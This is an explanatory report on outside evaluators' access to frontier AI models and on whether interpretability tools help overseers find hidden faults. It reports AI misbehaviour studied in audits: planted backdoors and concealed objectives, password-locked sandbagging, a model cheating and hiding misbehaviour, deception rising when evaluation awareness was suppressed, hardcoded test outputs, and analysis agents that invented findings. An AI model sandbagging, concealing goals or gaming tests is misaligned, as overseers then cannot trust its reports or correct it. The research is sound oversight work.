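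### Kinds and levels of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts to a model and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer). Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output token probabilities, or the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect everything inside the model, including activations and gradients, and fine-tune it with any training objective.

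A company can provide much of this through structured access, which lets an evaluator use the model through a controlled interface without holding its weights. Shevlane proposed this in 2022, and Bucknall and Trager investigated in 2023 which kinds of access outside researchers need. NDIF's remote experiments work similarly, although its models are open and its main purpose is to share hardware.

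*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3. The levels combine access to the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the company allows. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
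|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, training checkpoints, a version that does not refuse, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, claims about internal tests, how the filters work | Tool configurations and settings, detailed testing methods | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
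| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues count activations as grey-box in their definitions but leave them out of AL2, so an evaluator at that level could not run even a linear probe. They think companies could offer AL2 now, but AL3 was still experimental when they wrote in January 2026. As far as they could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

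Evaluators often got much less time than the table suggests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Deeper model access can partly make up for a short deadline, because token probabilities give precise results from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from answers alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

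These levels are easy to confuse with the four "AI Assurance Levels" from AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's levels as part of a separate framework for auditing AI companies.

### What European rules require

Charnock and colleagues defined their access levels partly to fill a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It allows "appropriate" to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but does not list what an evaluator should receive in each case. Charnock and colleagues interpret these phrases as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3, but warn that following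 best practice may not be enough to comply.

The Code is more definite about time, treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. For monitoring after release, it also requires signatories to give evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety measures and those versions' chains of thought.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not mention activations, but "other technical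 means" is probably broad enough to include them.

### The case against relying on answers

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and Charnock and colleagues build on it. They argue that some dangerous properties do not appear in the answers an evaluator happens to sample, that internal access helps find some of them, and that companies can provide it at acceptable risk.

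Sampling a model's answers can miss hidden behavior. Suppose three particular tokens trigger a backdoor in a model. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and an evaluator who tried 1,000 a second would need over 60,000 years to try them all. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly when it detects a test, and more answers of the same kind would not reveal this.

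Even limited internal information can help with rare behaviour. If an evaluator can see token probabilities, the chance that a model gives a particular answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ follows from

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose that a harmful answer begins with three tokens whose probabilities are 1%, 10% and 10%. The model will open with them once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this opening once, but one forward pass over the text gives the exact probability. The method works only for wording the evaluator thinks of. If the model could comply in thousands of different ways, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

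The added benefit of white-box access is less certain. Much of the evidence Charnock and colleagues cite comes from changing a model rather than interpreting its internals. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that normally stay hidden, and latent-space attacks alter activations to test whether a model will behave harmfully under pressure. Both can be valuable even if nobody can interpret any of the model's features. The evidence also comes from open models, and success there may not carry over to a company's largest closed model.

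Reading activations has a more mixed record. A simple prompting trick beat an activation oracle on one of three secret-keeping tasks, and activation inversion never identified the three-digit codes that triggered planted backdoors. So white-box access doesn't always help an evaluator find hidden triggers, the problem that makes sampling look inadequate. These results weaken the case for any particular tool more than the case for access, since evaluators can't test better tools on closed models until they have access.

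### What a company risks

Companies worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, and some outputs that look harmless do reveal a model's design. The vocabulary scores, for example, come from multiplying the model's last vector $h$, which has $d$ numbers, by the matrix $W_U$:

$$z = W_U\,h$$

Suppose a tiny model has three vocabulary entries and a residual stream of width $d = 1$, and $W_U$ holds the numbers 1, 2 and −1. If $h$ is 2, the scores are (2, 4, −2), and if $h$ is 3, they are (3, 6, −3). Every list of scores is a multiple of (1, 2, −1), so an evaluator who sees a few of them can tell that $d$ is 1. Similarly, each list of scores from Llama 3.1 405B contains 128,000 numbers, but all possible lists lie in a space of at most 16,384 dimensions. Someone who collected the full scores for slightly more than 16,384 varied prompts could work out the width of the model's residual stream,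 though rounding complicates this. Carlini and colleagues explored such attacks in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Knowing the width is far from having the model, but companies often keep the width secret.

Access to activations and gradients gives people more ways to reverse-engineer a model, and in some cases attackers might recover its weights. Evaluators could also misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues consider deliberate leaks unlikely and list safeguards already used in other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire, access limited to what each person needs, and document rooms on the company's premises.

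Some risks of wider access affect people outside the company. Evaluators often test a model's cyberattack skills with safeguards lowered, to measure what the underlying model can do. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of the test. The causes included the partners' configurations and controls as well as the models' growing abilities. Evaluators with wider access therefore need good security of their own, which is a burden on small organisations.

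Deeper access also takes staff time, because company engineers have to set up safeguards and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact at the company and common standards, so that each evaluation does not begin with a new negotiation. They also note that companies often volunteer for outside tests, and take this as a sign that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. But the tests companies had volunteered for were mostly short and black-box, which makes them weak evidence that companies would find months of white-box work worthwhile.

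### Ways to share a model without handing it over

A server-side interface is the simplest way to reduce the risk of leaks. It runs approved operations on the company's own machines, logs who did what, and returns only permitted results. Companies have already offered some grey-box functions this way, including token probabilities and fine-tuning. An interface for activations would need stricter rules than NDIF's, which do not keep weights secret.

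One possible rule limits how much data may leave the server. If a company hosting a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B let out 1 MB a day, copying its 810 GB of weights would take about 2,200 years. That daily megabyte could hold half a million probe scores at two bytes each. But the residual stream for a single token takes up 4.1 MB, so evaluators would have to do nearly all their analysis on the server. The limit would not protect small secrets, such as the number of layers.

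An interface protects the company better than it protects the evaluator. The company can read the evaluator's test prompts in the log and could train its next model to pass those tests. The evaluator also has to trust that the interface runs the same model as the public service.

Secure enclaves can deal with the first of these problems. An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program inside and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The company and the evaluator each use the fingerprint to check that the program is the one they agreed on. The company then sends in encrypted weights, the evaluator sends in encrypted prompts, and only the agreed results come out. If the processor is secure, the signature proves which program ran, but not that the program's test is a good one or that the company supplied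 the right weights.

Secure computation is already practical for some tests. MINT Research mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a private safety benchmark called AILuminate, and three Google DeepMind researchers wrote in an accompanying post that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the evaluator's questions from the developer is different from showing the model's activations to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues consider enclaves a possible route to white-box access, but say privacy tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

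Cryptographic proofs could help an evaluator check which model produced a result. The company first publishes a fingerprint $c$ of its weights $W$, calculated with a function $H$ that makes it practically impossible to find other weights with the same fingerprint. It later supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the evaluator that the company knows some $W$ satisfying

$$c = H(W) \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = f_W(x)$$

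without revealing $W$. Here $f_W(x)$ is the model's output for prompt $x$. The company could prove a probe score in the same way, by replacing the second equation with $s = v^\top h_\ell(x)$, where $v$ holds the probe's weights and $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The evaluator would then know that the score was correct without seeing the activation.

Such a proof would not show that the probe detects what it is labeled as detecting. It would show that customers get the same model only if the public service also supplied proofs for its answers. The computation required is a serious obstacle, because the proof has to cover the whole forward pass, which for Llama 3.1 405B involves about 400 billion multiplications per token. These proofs are still a research proposal and not yet a practical way to inspect the largest models.

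### Testing from outside

So far, contracts between companies and evaluators have mattered more than cryptography. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for approval. Its contract extracts define "confidential information" to include the outputs of unreleased models and any work that assessors produce with them. An assessor who found that an unreleased model would help with a cyberattack would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to publish the finding. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

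METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked under such an agreement when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. OpenAI gave it access through an interface to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. METR also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, all the model access was black-box.

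OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. If a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer or it might have learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems. Those systems include training and monitoring records as well as activations, so even a perfect white-box interface to the finished model would not give METR everything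 it needs.

### Working inside the company

A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 gave outside researchers more access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and supplied devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

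Permission to inspect material on site doesn't help much if people don't have time to review it. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. They initially had two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

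In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with this kind of access. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does, and to publish their evidence and conclusions when the company can't release the underlying information.

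NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

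The ban on disclosing the model's architecture could be a problem for anyone studying its internals. Activation patching, for example, requires a researcher to know which layers the model has and what each part computes. An interface could hide some of these details behind general commands, but the evaluator would then have to rely on the company's description of what each command does.

METR is so far the only organisation with employee-like access, the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is still developing. Second-tier evaluators get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Evaluators in the first tier, the lowest, investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is using first-tier access to check the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

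### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines terms that thezvi quoted with details from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential evidence |
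| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results; six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

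Apollo's and METR's agreements fit badly into the AL1 to AL3 scale. Both organizations can send prompts to checkpoints, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access (AL1). But Apollo also receives the reasoning and rewards from training runs, which is much more information than AL1 includes. Those records may well be more useful than activations for a question such as whether training rewarded deception.

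Of the four, Goodfire has the clearest access to model internals but the weakest oversight role, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. If Goodfire finds a fault, OpenAI can fix it sooner, but the public may learn little about how common such faults are.

Critics focused on how these terms differed from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Apollo's researchers can speak only to approved staff. If anyone else contacts them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They cannot publish what an employee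 tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

These rules matter more because OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, says the company can often approve each member of an assessor's team. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

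OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because it is unfavourable. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to allow independent assessments.

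The critics are right that the agreements do not provide employee-like access. A lack of standards can explain why the terms vary, but not why they fall short of what Altman had promised two months earlier. Trade secrets are a better reason for caution, although Anthropic has similar secrets and had already given METR broader access. The agreements are still a large improvement on testing a finished model through an interface for a week. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, and Apollo has four months, several times the 20 working days in the Code of Practice.

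Both companies still choose their evaluators, which experts cited by NDTV consider a threat to independence. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the contract protects its right to publish. The Commission can avoid this problem by appointing its own experts, but they would still depend on the developer's engineers for access to a closed model's internals.

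## Whether overseers learn more with these tools

Evaluators negotiate for access to a model's activations because they expect it to help them judge the model. Many papers on interpretability tools do not test this. They show that a tool's output is accurate or predicts something about the model, but not that a person who uses the tool learns more than one who only talks to the model.

### What a fair test needs

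A fair test starts with a fact about a model that the experimenters know and the overseers do not. Experimenters usually create one by training the model to behave oddly and to hide it. Some overseers then look for the fact with the tool and others without it, for the same length of time. The tool's benefit, often called uplift, is the difference between their success rates:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{prompts and tool}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{prompts only})$$

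Whether a tool helps depends on what investigators could find without it. An investigator who finds 40% of hidden behaviours with a new tool has gained nothing if skilled prompting alone would have found 45%. The secret-keeping tests of activation oracles showed that this is a real possibility.

The test should also include normal models, because an overseer who flags every model will catch every bad one, and false alarms can only occur on normal models.

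### Games with human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of people to work out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. When a team combines several techniques, it is also hard to tell how much each one helped. The game included no normal models, so it could not measure false alarms, and it can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer.

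*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute that added normal models. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, meant to mislead the investigators. A second team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models.

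After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two correctly. They would also have got two right by calling all five models sandbaggers without investigating.

The probes did better than reading transcripts, and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But they gave false alarms on quirks, and the investigators found their scores hard to interpret and trust. The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer from a test, which restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. To use this method, an evaluator needs permission to fine-tune the model, but not to read its activations.

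The opposing team built its models to evade detection, so sandbagging that arises by accident might be easier to find. The game also had only one team of investigators and no comparison team without probes, so it does not measure how much the probes helped.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues got such figures by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh on the same model any number of times. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The team then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination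 of behaviour, teaching method and confession training, 56 in all.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most setups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 setups.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
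|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

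The three best tools need no access to activations. In text completion, the model continues a raw document instead of answering a user. In the second technique, it writes what a user might say next, and in prefilling, it continues an answer from opening words it is given. These unusual formats can bring out things the model learned to keep out of its normal replies. The tools helped only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them.

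Five tools worked on the model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their results depended heavily on how the model had learned the hidden behaviour. With the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the conversation-trained ones.

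Those losses are too small to be sure of. There are 14 models of each of the four kinds, so the score without tools is based on 224 runs and has a standard error of up to about three points. The difference between 35.5% and 58.0%, which covers all 56 models, is far too large to be due to chance.

The comparison may be unfair to some of the white-box tools, though. The autoencoders, logit lens and oracles read activations from only 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only when the user claims to work at Anthropic may leave little trace in those activations. The investigator could give the second model a hint about which prompts to write, and the 25,000-token limit did not count the tools' own output. The results therefore apply to these versions of the tools, and an overseer who could use an oracle on a suspicious conversation might do better.

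Ten guesses are also generous. An overseer whose list contains one correct suspicion and nine wrong ones still has to investigate all ten.

### When the investigator misses the evidence

A tool helps only if the investigator uses it, notices the relevant output and draws the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues saw failures at each step, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available without the second model, the investigator never used it, so even a perfect tool could have helped in at most the remaining third.

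Sparse autoencoders gave the investigator useful clues about two models, but it made good use of them with only one. That model criticised AI regulation, and without tools the investigator found the behaviour in 1 run of 16. When it saw feature labels about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and prefilling with a second model raised it to 15. The other model wrote code that passed tests by hardcoding the expected results. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the behaviour.

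Misleading output is worse than a missed clue because the investigator spends time on it. Steering models towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, which the investigator pursued instead of asking questions that would have worked. That explains how an extra tool can reduce the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Haiku is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. People may cope better with noisy output than agents do, or they may do the same things more slowly.

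### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hidden behaviours trained into a model are easy to score, but the training may also make them easier to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation tools on oddities that arose without such training.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The parameter names led it to give the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

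An automated system found thousands of such oddities and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. The renaming changed the rate by 83 points. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each claim from the transcript, either alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

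None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either model studied. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result, and so did an overnight search for better prompts and settings. Several of the researchers had helped build the oracles and the natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but without connecting them. A language model that checked the autoencoder's descriptions found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had worked. A planted secret stands out immediately because the word is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. With `randomNum`, by contrast, everything relevant was already in the prompt.

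Karvonen and colleagues say such tools gave "clear uplift" in earlier tests on specially trained models. That overstates the results of *AuditBench*, where the tools helped on one of four kinds of model. Still, the contrast between planted and natural behaviour is plausible, so success in an auditing game may not carry over to ordinary faults.

The experiment excluded activation patching and steering because anyone allowed to intervene could almost run the test itself, so its results are not evidence against tools that change activations. For questions of this type, an overseer may not need internals at all, since a complete investigation by editing prompts cost $1 to $2. Internals matter more for questions that editing prompts can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it represented the situation as a test.

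Some researchers reply that activation tools are meant to suggest explanations, which people can then test by other means. That is a reasonable use, but Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the explanation, and found that Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because somebody had translated the prompts in its training data but not the replies.

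### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 cards describe white-box reviews. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. According to noqta.tn (2026), it also used natural language autoencoders in this audit and found signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so.

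Anthropic used gradients to find the features that most affected Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels have the same weaknesses as any other feature label, however alarming they sound. A feature called "strategic manipulation" might also respond when the model processes text about manipulation or rejects it as an option.

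The review of Claude Opus 4.7 found something that transcripts alone would not have suggested. Allthings.how reports that fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned being evaluated. Yet when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. This evidence is stronger than a label or a probe score because it comes from an intervention. Its meaning still depends on what else the suppression affected, and one useful check is whether suppressing unrelated directions by the same amount also makes the model more deceptive. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it.

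Unlike an auditing game, these reviews have no known answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability on questions where nobody can check the result, such as whether a model is aware of being tested without saying so, or has negative emotions it doesn't express. They add that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

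Checking whether several automated reviewers agree helps only partly. The LessWrong forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under review, so they may share its assumptions.

The overall verdicts also don't show what the white-box work added, because they combine many kinds of test. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as very low, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. A developer could measure the contribution of white-box work fairly easily by having its reviewers write down a verdict before they see any white-box evidence, then publishing any changes they make after seeing it.

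### Studies with people

There are very few controlled studies of people using these tools, and they mostly measure something other than success at inspecting a model.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study described here, with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. PatchLens is a website that runs the logit lens and activation patching on a 70-billion-parameter model through NDIF. Users see a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and patch an activation by dragging one cell onto another. Thirty-two people used PatchLens, and the other 29 used Transformer Explainer, a website that teaches the parts of a transformer with a small GPT-2.

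On a 13-question test about how language models work, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 answers, so the groups may have learned equally well, or the Transformer Explainer group may have learned more. A large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

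Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The designs partly explain this, because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. They rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30, even though they answered fewer questions correctly. The difference in ratings is small enough to be chance, but overseers should not assume they have learned more because they feel they understand more.

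The main limitation for an overseer is that the test covered language models in general, and neither group had to discover anything about a particular model. The study also had no group without a tool.

An earlier workshop came closer to real inspection. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B to explore their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting. One student wrote a list pairing "man" with "woman" and "actor" with "actress", ending in "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion from this, and others asked for ways to change the model as well as observe it, so Lincroft and colleagues added patching.

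*ConceptViz* (2025) presents an interface for exploring sparse autoencoder features and reports a user study with 12 computer science students, all of whom had already taken part in research on language models. The study examined how well the parts of the interface helped the students explore features and how usable the whole system was. Because the participants were few and already knew the subject, the study provides little evidence about how an outside regulator would fare.

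Work with ordinary users began earlier. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them, such as their age, gender, education and social class. Users could change an inference and see how the answers changed. People who tried the dashboard valued seeing these estimates and felt more in control. Those benefits matter to users, but we can't tell from satisfaction ratings whether the estimates help someone discover an unknown fault.

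### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents increasingly do the reading and experimenting. Transluce's Docent, for instance, uses language models to search and summarise large collections of agent transcripts. The overseer then reads a summary written by a second model, which may have relied on feature labels written by a third. Each step can lose information and introduce mistakes.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that runs its own experiments on a model. They gave it circuits, which are groups of components that earlier researchers had found to perform a particular task. One circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out what each component does. It could use the logit lens, patch activations, look at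 attention scores and write new prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per component.

On six such tasks, its explanations often matched those published by human experts. But a single call to the same model, with a fixed set of results and no chance to run experiments, did about as well. The extra experiments may have been useless, but Haklay and colleagues partly blame the scoring, which compares only final answers and ignores how well they were tested.

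The published answers were not always right either. Experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token got the head's highest score only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

Claude also already knew some of the answers. When asked to recall the circuit for the "Mary and John" task, it listed the heads and their roles without running an experiment, although it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also remembered parts of the circuit. The researchers then mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Performance stayed about the same until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then dropped sharply. So the agent did not rely on memory alone, but its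 performance at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or an ability to find the signal despite the noise.

Published circuits are the easiest test to score when validating an agent before using it on a new model, but descriptions of them are also the most likely to be in its training data. This is a serious problem because the agent may recall a circuit instead of finding it.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between them. Let $a$ be a head's average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

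$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

For a head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is more like those in another group. On the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28. The agent found some real structure, but much less than the experts did.

This checks how an agent groups components but doesn't test its descriptions of them. The agent could correctly group heads that work alike and still give the group the wrong label.

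### Seventy thousand messages

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is an example of delegated reading under time pressure. *METR's Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and its three investigators had six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At normal reading speed, one person would need more than a working week to read one million tokens of English, and over 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

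The investigators used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes managed other agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check. METR reports that one agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, which nobody noticed for some time, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Summaries also tended to be written from the point of view of the agents they described, and one did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive.

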